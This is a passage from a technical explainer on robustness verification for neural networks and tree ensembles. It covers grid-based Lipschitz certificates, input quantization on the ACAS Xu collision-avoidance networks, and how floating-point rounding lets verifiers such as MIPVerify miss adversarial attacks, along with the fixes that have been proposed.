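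*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses Lipschitz constants to cover these gaps. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a class's score can change per unit of distance. If a score has a constant of 2, moving the input by 0.05 changes that score by at most 0.1.

Their grid contains inputs that differ from the original by a whole number of steps of size τ in every feature. With n features, every input in the region lies within half the diagonal of a grid cell from some grid point. Half the diagonal is

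- ½ × n × τ for L1,
- ½ × √n × τ for L2,
- ½ × τ for L-infinity.

Let g be the gap between the highest and second-highest scores at a grid point, and let H be the largest sum of the Lipschitz constants of the top-scoring class and any one other class. Moving half the diagonal of a grid cell away from the point can reduce the gap by at most H times that distance. If g is at least this large, no other class can score higher than the top-scoring class anywhere in the cell around the point.

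For example, suppose H is 4 and τ is 0.1, with distances in L-infinity. Half a diagonal is 0.05, so the gap can shrink by at most 0.2. A grid point with a gap of 0.35 is therefore safe, along with the area around it. A gap of 0.15 is too small to show whether the surrounding area is safe. Halving τ would lower the required gap to 0.1, but it would also add grid points that might have smaller gaps.

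The nearest misclassified grid point gives an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance. Wu and colleagues prove that if every grid point meets the condition on g, the true distance is at most half a diagonal shorter, so subtracting half a diagonal gives a lower bound.

For L1 and L2, this condition is so strict that it rarely helps to locate an attack. Half a cell's diagonal is at least one grid step in L2 with four or more features, and in L1 with two or more, so the safe area around each grid point includes its immediate neighbours. If the condition holds and the network classifies the original input correctly, it must also classify the neighbours correctly, then their neighbours, and so on across the whole region. The condition can therefore hold only if the region contains no misclassified grid point. In these cases, the theorem certifies the whole region as robust. A verifier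 can still find a lower bound on the distance by checking increasingly large regions until one fails.

The certificate also depends on a correct Lipschitz constant. An overestimate makes the grid finer than necessary, while an underestimate can cause the verifier to miss attacks between grid points.

For 8-bit images, a grid with steps of 1/255 contains every image that the attacker can submit. The verifier would need no Lipschitz constant, because the attacker can't submit an image that lies between grid points, but it would still have to check far too many images.

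Wu and colleagues prove that their method takes time polynomial in the budget divided by τ, but exponential in the number of features. Their tool, DeepGame, therefore bounds the safe distance instead of checking the whole grid. One search finds attacks, which give an upper bound, and another gradually raises the lower bound, the distance known to be safe. On one MNIST image, after a few rounds, the L2 bounds were 0.012 and 2.84, a ratio of more than 200. The lower bound covers little more than a change of three grey levels to one pixel. Each round of the second search took minutes at first and hours later.

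The worst-case difficulty also remains when inputs are restricted to a grid. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding attacks on ReLU networks is NP-complete even if all inputs have a fixed number of digits and a minimum distance between them.

### Rounding the inputs of a neural network

Another option is to round every input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network. Jia and Rinard (2021) add a layer that does this in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. The network behind that layer can receive only a finite number of different inputs, and a verifier can test each of them. The result is exact for the deployed network, which includes the rounding layer, and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant.

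Their example is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu. The system was originally a very large table of recommended manoeuvres, and engineers trained small neural networks to replace it because the table took up too much memory. Each network receives five numbers that describe the two aircraft:

| Input | Grid values |
|---|---|
| distance to the other aircraft | 32 |
| direction of the other aircraft | 41 |
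| heading of the other aircraft | 41 |
| own speed | 4 |
| speed of the other aircraft | 4 |

Multiplying these gives 860,672 possible inputs. Jia and Rinard trained two networks of different sizes and ran each on every input, using one processor core. This took 0.38 seconds for the smaller network and 0.87 seconds for the larger. A verifier can then check any number of safety properties against the outputs.

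For comparison, Jia and Rinard ran ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, on one property. It requires the network to recommend a strong left turn when another aircraft is close by in a particular position. ReluVal took 0.62 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger one, using several cores. Jia and Rinard's method took 0.002 seconds for the 60 grid inputs they counted for this property.

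ReluVal checks the original network on every real-valued input in the region, while enumeration checks the rounded network, so the speed-up is useful only if the rounded network is good enough to deploy. Here the grid matches the original table, so rounding does not change the network's answers at its training points. Between those points, the rounded network gives the answer for the nearest training point. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which using the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively. The extra rounding layer increased the running time by about 2%.

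The verifier must also include every grid point that an input covered by the property can round to. The property applies to directions between −0.4 and −0.14 radians, and the grid's directions are about 0.157 apart. A direction of −0.4 rounds to −0.471, so the network receives a direction outside the range for some inputs inside it. Jia and Rinard's formal method includes such points, but their count of 60 fits only the two directions inside the range, −0.314 and −0.157. Including the third would raise the count to at least 90. Testing all 860,672 inputs avoids the problem and still takes less than a second.

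Enumeration can also run on the same program and hardware as the deployed system, so the verifier does not need a separate model of the system's floating-point arithmetic.

### Growth with the number of features

Testing every grid point is practical only when there are few features, because each new feature multiplies the number of points. The following table assumes an L-infinity attacker and features far enough from the ends of their range to move in both directions. Each feature then has 3 possible values with a budget of one step and 51 with a budget of 25 steps.

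| Features | Inputs with a budget of 1 step | Inputs with a budget of 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2,601 |
| 5 | 243 | 345 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| 784 | about 10^374 | about 5 × 10^1338 |

Jia and Rinard's larger network processed about a million inputs per second. At that speed, checking every combination of values for 5 features with a budget of 25 steps each would take about six minutes, while 10 features would take about 3,800 years. Coarser grids help only a little. Reducing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels to black or white would still leave about 10^236 possible images.

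The knapsack table grows much more slowly than the number of possible inputs because it records how much of the budget the attacker has used instead of the value of every feature. A mid-grey image with 784 pixels has more than 10^54 whole-number images within an L1 budget of 25 steps. For a large-spread ensemble, the table covers all of them with 26 columns, one for each number of steps used from 0 to 25.

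## Floating-point errors that round the wrong way

Whole-number costs add up exactly, but most classifiers and verifiers use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after almost every operation in a direction nobody chose. Deliberately rounding distances down in a tree verifier can only cause false alarms, but a floating-point error can also make a distance too large or hide a change in a score, so the verifier may miss an attack.

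### A sum that depends on its order

A floating-point number has a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent that sets its size. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits, and single precision keeps 24, or about 7. The gaps between neighbouring numbers therefore grow as the numbers get larger. Neighbouring doubles are about 2 × 10^-16 apart just above 1, but 16,384 apart near 10^20. By default, the computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can store.

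Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example

10^20 + 2020 − 10^20.

A computer that evaluates 10^20 + 2,020 − 10^20 from left to right rounds the first sum back to 10^20 and returns 0. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it returns 2,020. Suppose the two large numbers are parts of a score that cancel out, and 2,020 is the amount by which an attack raises the score of the wrong class. A verifier that uses the first order computes no change and certifies the input, even though a deployed classifier that uses the second order misclassifies the attacked version.

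Rounding can also push a distance over the budget. Suppose an attacker with an L1 budget of 0.6 changes three features by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which uses the budget exactly. In double precision, adding these from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, so the verifier rules out the attack. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives a total of 0.6, and the verifier finds the attack.

Floating-point errors can occur in the verifier's calculations or in the classifier's. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) treats the two separately, because a verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still give a wrong result for a classifier that rounds.

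### Attacks on verifiers called complete

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) attacks MIPVerify, which its developers presented as sound and complete. MIPVerify turns a neural network into a MILP problem and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver that works in double precision.

They trained one small network on MNIST and one on CIFAR10, and picked 32 certified test images for each. They darkened each image until darkening it by another ten-millionth would have lost MIPVerify's certificate. They then used the verifier to find the most dangerous change within the budget, and added tiny random changes until the real program misclassified the image. They repeated this for five ways of running the same network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

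| Way of running the network | Attacks found, MNIST (of 32) | Attacks found, CIFAR10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The attacks succeeded in 82 of the 320 attempts. The Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these successes. All the attacks start from specially darkened images, so the experiment refutes the guarantee but doesn't show that ordinary images are at much risk.

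Jia and Rinard also tried an incomplete verifier, CROWN. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were too loose for it to certify the borderline cases where rounding matters. But when they designed a network to fool CROWN, they found attacks against all five ways of running it.

Zombori and colleagues also let the attacker design the network. Their network contains a neuron that adds a huge number, subtracts it and adds 1. The deployed program adds the 1 last, which preserves it, but a solver may process the terms in an order that loses the 1 to rounding. The 1 acts as a switch that changes the network's answer. They ran MIPVerify with three solvers on 500 versions of this network, trying 17 sizes of the huge number for each. MIPVerify classified every version as safe with every solver, although an attack always existed.

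They then built the switch into an ordinary MNIST classifier. Raising the top-left pixel above 0.05 made the network shift each prediction to the next digit. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 could therefore make the network misclassify every image. MIPVerify reported 4.38% error under attack, the same as for the original network.

Zombori and colleagues defend against their attack by changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. In about half of cases, the change permanently disables the switch. In a test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify found the attack on 98.3% of the images. The researchers offer this defence only against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

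### Inflated certified distances

Rounding can cause errors even for linear classifiers, where an exact formula gives the minimal adversarial distance. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses a class according to the sign of the total. Under L2, the distance from an input x to the nearest misclassified input is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where w is the list of weights, b is the constant and ‖w‖ is the L2 length of w.

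Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for attacks within the computed value of R. They moved the input straight towards the boundary between the classes by that distance, then tried many neighbouring floating-point inputs. Because the computed size of an attack may also be too small, they made both a lenient count of successes, which measures the attack in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and a strict count, which uses an upper bound on its true size.

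On random linear classifiers with up to 100 features, success rates rose with the number of features and levelled off at around 50% on the lenient count and 5% on the strict one. Jin and colleagues also trained 45 linear classifiers, each to distinguish two MNIST digits. The highest success rate for any of them was 23.24% on the lenient count and 0.16% on the strict one. Most lenient successes therefore depend on how the computer measures the attack, and the strict ones are the clearest evidence of missed attacks.

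For neural networks, they gave only lenient counts. They found an attack, measured its distance, and used a verifier to check whether the network was robust up to that distance.

| Verifier and network | Attacks tested | Wrongly certified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, very small network | 2,078 | 53 | 2.6% |
| MILP, ordinary network | 9,671 | 1,531 | 15.8% |
| MILP, network trained to have positive weights | 8,406 | 5,108 | 60.8% |

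Subtracting a small fixed amount from every certified distance can fail to fix the problem because the size of the error depends on the model and the input. Jin and colleagues built linear classifiers with weights of 3.3 × 10^-9 and feature values of 3.3 × 10^9. The error in the certified distance grew with the number of features and reached about 1,000, so subtracting 0.1 would not help. Jia and Rinard similarly warn against verifying a network for a budget of 0.1 and then claiming robustness only for 0.09999.

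### Ideal and deployed models

A verifier usually analyses an ideal model that computes every score exactly. Szász and colleagues showed that a correct bound on the ideal model's scores need not hold for the deployed model. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the order of additions or the precision of the machine that runs them, and used these networks to mislead every sound verifier they knew of. Such a network can behave well on the developer's computer but give different answers on the user's.

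The problem also affects verifiers that avoid rounding in their own calculations. One is the certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray presented in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025). It uses Lipschitz constants to check that the right class's lead over every other class is larger than the most that lead could shrink within the budget. The certifier uses exact fractions, and a computer-checked proof shows that it is correct for a network that computes exactly.

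The Lipschitz constant usually overestimates how fast the lead falls, and that overestimate might be large enough to cover the network's rounding errors. Murray tested this on three single-precision networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, and collected 30 false certificates for each, at budgets between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual L2 budgets of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray searched for attacks on every certified test image, using only valid 8-bit images, and found none.

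Murray got a different result after altering the networks. In the MNIST network, Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it at the output, which makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding loses much of the detail in the neurons' original values. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found attacks within the usual budget on 24 of these. Similar changes to the other two networks produced attacks on 204 certified Fashion-MNIST images and 370 certified CIFAR10 images. The true counts may be higher because the search can miss attacks.

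Rounding therefore seems to pose little danger when someone verifies an ordinary single-precision network they trained themselves, but it matters much more when they verify a network from an untrusted source.

### Precision in tree ensembles

Tree ensembles have fewer sources of rounding error, because comparing two stored numbers is exact and the leaf an input reaches determines the tree's score. The computer can still round when it converts the input to another format and when it adds up the leaf scores.

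The scikit-learn library converts a decision tree's inputs to single precision but stores its thresholds in double precision. Suppose a tree tests whether x ≤ 0.1, and the original input is exactly the double-precision number for 0.1. In a verifier that works entirely in double precision, the input passes the test. The nearest single-precision number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, which is above the threshold, so the deployed tree sends the input down the other branch.

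XGBoost uses single precision for both features and thresholds, which avoids this mismatch inside the library. A verifier that reads the original data in double precision can still produce different results from XGBoost.

The difference grows with the feature value. Suppose a feature counts bytes of network traffic, the tree tests whether x ≤ 16,777,216, and the input is 16,777,218. An attacker who lowers the count by 1 gets 16,777,217. Single precision cannot store that number, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216, and the input crosses the threshold. A double-precision verifier calculates that the attacker needs a change of 2, so with an L1 budget of 1 it misses the attack.

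The verifier can avoid this error by measuring the distance to the first original value that the deployed program sends to the other side of the threshold. Each threshold has only one such value in each direction, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

To allow for rounding in the total score, the verifier can use a standard limit on addition errors. If the computer adds n numbers, the error is at most about (n − 1) × u times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, about 0.00000006 in single precision. For 100 trees with leaf scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the limit is about

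99 × 0.00000006 × 50 ≈ 0.0003.

A verifier that adds the scores exactly can therefore certify a negative input only if the highest total an attacker can reach is more than 0.0003 below the decision threshold. It could raise a false alarm when that total falls within the gap. If the developer stores leaf scores as whole-number multiples of a small fixed step, the deployed program can add them exactly in any order, and the verifier doesn't need this margin.

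### Tolerances in MILP solvers

MILP solvers accept solutions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. By default, Gurobi allows a constraint to be off by up to 0.000001 and treats a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. It also stops searching once the best solution it has found appears to be within 0.01% of the optimum.

The tolerance on constraints often leads to false alarms. The solver may return an attack that is slightly over budget or leaves the score just short of the decision threshold. This may be one reason the solver in Zaro's experiment returned attacks that failed to fool the real model. Running the attack on the real model exposes the error but, as with rounded costs, doesn't prove that the input is robust.

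The stopping rule can make a verifier miss attacks. Suppose the attacker's budget is 0.1, the true minimal adversarial distance is 0.099998, and the best attack the solver has found is at 0.100005. These distances differ by less than 0.01%, so the solver may stop. A verifier that uses the distance of the best attack would then certify the input. It should instead use the solver's lower bound, which cannot exceed 0.099998 in exact arithmetic.

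Strict comparisons are also difficult to encode. To fail a test such as x ≤ 10, the attacker has to move x above 10, but a MILP constraint can only require x to be at least some number. A developer might require x ≥ 10.0001, but the verifier would then miss real attacks that put x between 10 and 10.0001. Requiring only x ≥ 10 avoids missing these attacks, although it can raise a false alarm if the attacker can reach 10 but not exceed it.

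A solver can remain unsound even when its tolerances are reduced. It divides the search into branches and discards any branch that, according to its calculations, contains no suitable solution. A rounding error in these calculations can make the solver discard a branch that contains a real attack.

### Directed rounding

Interval arithmetic prevents the verifier's own rounding from causing a missed attack. It replaces each number with an interval that contains the true value. After every operation, the computer rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval contains the exact result.

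Suppose a computer keeps only three decimal digits, and a linear classifier has two weights of 1 and no constant. For the input (0.7, 0.3), the score is 1 and the true minimal adversarial distance is 1/√2, or about 0.7071.

| Step | Exact value | Rounded to nearest | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Length of w | 1.41421… | 1.41 | 1.41 to 1.42 |
| Score divided by length | 0.70710… | 0.709 | 0.704 to 0.710 |

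Ordinary rounding gives a certified distance of 0.709, but an attacker with a budget of 0.708 can change the classifier's answer, so this certificate is false. The lower end of the interval, 0.704, is a safe certified distance. With this distance, the verifier raises a false alarm only if the budget is between 0.704 and the true distance.

Jin and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic works for any certified distance that is sound in exact arithmetic, provided every operation in the calculation has a safe interval version. When they used it on their random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to zero on both counts.

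Longer calculations can produce wider intervals and therefore more false alarms. For the certificate to apply to the deployed model, the intervals must also include that model's rounding errors. Jia and Rinard point out that the result may then depend on details such as whether the program uses the Winograd method.

### Safe bounds from an approximate solver

A verifier can also obtain a safe result from an ordinary solver that makes rounding errors. Neumaier and Shcherbina described how in *Safe Bounds in Linear and Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2004). The verifier uses the solver's approximate answer in a separate calculation with directed rounding, which gives a valid bound even if that answer is inaccurate.

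In the earlier ensemble of three trees, suppose the attacker has an L1 budget of 6 and needs a gain of 1.25. The solver returns a candidate penalty of 0.16 per unit of distance. For each tree, the verifier subtracts the penalty for reaching each leaf from that leaf's gain, then takes the largest result, or zero if all are negative.

| Tree | Best leaf | Gain | Distance | Gain minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
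| 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | D | 0.5 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | F | 0.5 | 3 | 0.02 |

The attacker's total gain is at most the sum of the last column plus the price of the whole budget:

0.18 + 0.02 + 6 × 0.16 = 1.16.

This is less than 1.25, so the input is robust. The bound holds because the distance penalty for any attack within the budget is at most 6 × 0.16, and the attack's remaining gain from each tree is at most the amount in the table.

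The Lagrange multiplier does not have to be accurate. A multiplier of 0.15 gives a bound of 1.20, which is also valid and still certifies the input. A poor multiplier can only loosen the bound and cause false alarms. But the verifier must round the final calculation up.

The exact knapsack table gives a largest gain of 1.0 for the same budget. The price method gives a higher bound because it also covers fractional choices of leaves, which a real attacker cannot use. A MILP solver can improve the bound by splitting the problem into branches with some choices fixed. To remain sound, it may discard a branch only when the safe bound for that branch rules out an attack.

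A solver could instead use exact fractions throughout. Jia and Rinard thought this would probably be too slow for neural networks, and noted that the results would apply only to a network that also computes exactly. They considered directed rounding more practical. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later used a MILP method with intervals to account for the deployed network's rounding. According to Murray, its experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and networks about ten times smaller than Murray's.

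### Error terms for a deployed network

Murray's certifier uses the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and separately calculates how much rounding can change the deployed network's scores. No Lipschitz constant can describe the deployed network directly, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

The certifier starts with the lead that the deployed network actually gives to the right class, and subtracts three amounts for each competing class:

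1. the largest possible rounding error at the original input, which gives a lower bound on the ideal network's lead there,
2. the Lipschitz constant times the budget, which gives a lower bound on the ideal network's lead at any input within the budget,
3. the largest possible rounding error at any of those inputs, which gives a lower bound on the deployed network's lead.

If the result is positive for every competing class, the deployed network is robust on that input. For example, suppose the lead is 2.0, the Lipschitz constant is 5 and the budget is 0.3. In exact arithmetic, the lead is always at least 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the two error terms are 0.1 each, the deployed network's lead is at least 0.3, and the certifier accepts the input. The error terms reduce the certified distance from 2.0/5 = 0.4 to 1.8/5 = 0.36, if they stay at 0.1 as the budget grows.

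The certifier calculates the error terms one layer at a time. Each layer can amplify the error from the previous layer and adds some of its own. The certifier also checks that no number can become too large for the computer to store. The bound holds for any order of addition, but it assumes standard floating-point operations and does not cover every specialised hardware method.

These worst-case errors are often much larger than the real ones. Before deploying a network, a developer can run it in both single and double precision and measure the difference. Murray uses these measurements, plus a small allowance for errors in double precision, to tighten the bounds without losing soundness.

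The following table gives verified accuracy for six single-precision networks under L2 attacks. HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 features, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters. The times are for running the certifier on a laptop and exclude a calculation it performs once per network.

| Dataset | Budget | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case error terms | With measurements | Time per input |
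|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 2–5 ms |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 4–9 ms |
| CIFAR10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 6–14 ms |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 4–14 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 4–8 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 8–16 ms |

With measurements, the loss is less than 1.3 percentage points on every dataset except CIFAR10, where it is 8.4 points. Most of these losses are probably false alarms, at least for the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, because Murray found no attacks on their certified test images at these budgets.

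CIFAR10 does worse because rounding errors depend on the size of the whole input, while the ideal network's lead only has to withstand a change as large as the budget. The average CIFAR10 input has an L2 length about 200 times its budget, compared with about 35 times for EMNIST with 62 classes. Network size does not explain this difference, because both networks have the same hidden layers. Size still matters somewhat. When Murray widened the HIGGS network's layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the share of certificates lost to worst-case error terms rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points.

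Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier tests. It certified no images at the usual budgets for the three networks with large added constants, which is sound but gives the user no useful guarantee. It also certified nothing in half precision, a format with only 11 significant binary digits. In double precision, the error terms caused no loss.

For the first three datasets, the column that assumes exact arithmetic corresponds to the earlier certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray. That certifier uses exact fractions, so it loses nothing to its own rounding, but it took tens of hours to calculate the constants for the first layer of the CIFAR10 network. Murray's later certifier calculates these constants in double precision and adds a safe allowance for rounding. It took 19.5 seconds for the whole CIFAR10 network, and the largest calculation took about three minutes.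 Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but no formal proof covers the Python program that ran the experiments.

#### Other verifiers that include rounding

GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards, adds an allowance for rounding to every multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the network. Murray tested it with a setting that left out some of the rounding, which favored GPUPoly in the comparison. The remaining allowances still reduced its verified accuracy from 49.43% to 17.49% on Fashion-MNIST and from 54.54% to 0.69% on EMNIST with 47 classes. On MNIST, they reduced it by only 0.36 percentage points. GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image. The tools' absolute accuracies are not directly comparable, because GPUPoly was tested against a smaller set of changes.

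Another method is to translate the network into ordinary program code and check that code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested several general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 false alarms. Adding the MUSL library's code for standard mathematical functions reduced its false alarms to 25. PeSCo wrongly declared 10 unsafe programs safe, and 27 with the MUSL code, so a tool that checks the actual code can still be unreliable.

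Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network so that rounding errors cannot affect the result. If every exact output is a multiple of some step, and the computer's error is always less than half a step, rounding the output to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. The verifier and the deployed network then agree. Whole-number leaf scores in a tree ensemble work the same way. To use this method, the developer has to train the network with restricted weights and internal values.

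### Scoring in the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, compares verifiers each year on the same networks, properties and time limits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give its scoring rules:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct proof that the property holds | 10 |
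| Correct counterexample | 10 |
| "Unknown", timeout or program error | 0 |
| Incorrect result | −150 |

A tool loses 150 points if it misses an attack or reports one that does not exist, which cancels 15 correct results worth 10 points each. A tool that is unsure should therefore give an answer only if the chance that it is right is above 93.75%. If it wrongly suspects an attack but answers "unknown", it only forgoes the 10 points it could have earned.

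The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one claiming an attack must provide a valid counterexample. The organisers run the counterexample's input through onnxruntime, a standard program for running neural networks, and ignore the outputs the tool reported. Because onnxruntime uses floating-point arithmetic, an attack that works only because of its rounding could count against a tool whose proof is correct for the network in exact arithmetic. A missed attack may go unpenalised if no other tool finds it.

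Kaulen and colleagues note that the penalty has increased since 2022. The VNN-COMP organizers planned to settle the 2026 rules by 1 May, so the current scores may differ from those for 2025.

The scoring discourages wrong answers, but tools can do well without accounting for rounding. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which came first and second in 2025, are among the verifiers that Murray lists as assuming exact arithmetic. PyRAT, which uses interval arithmetic with directed rounding, came third.
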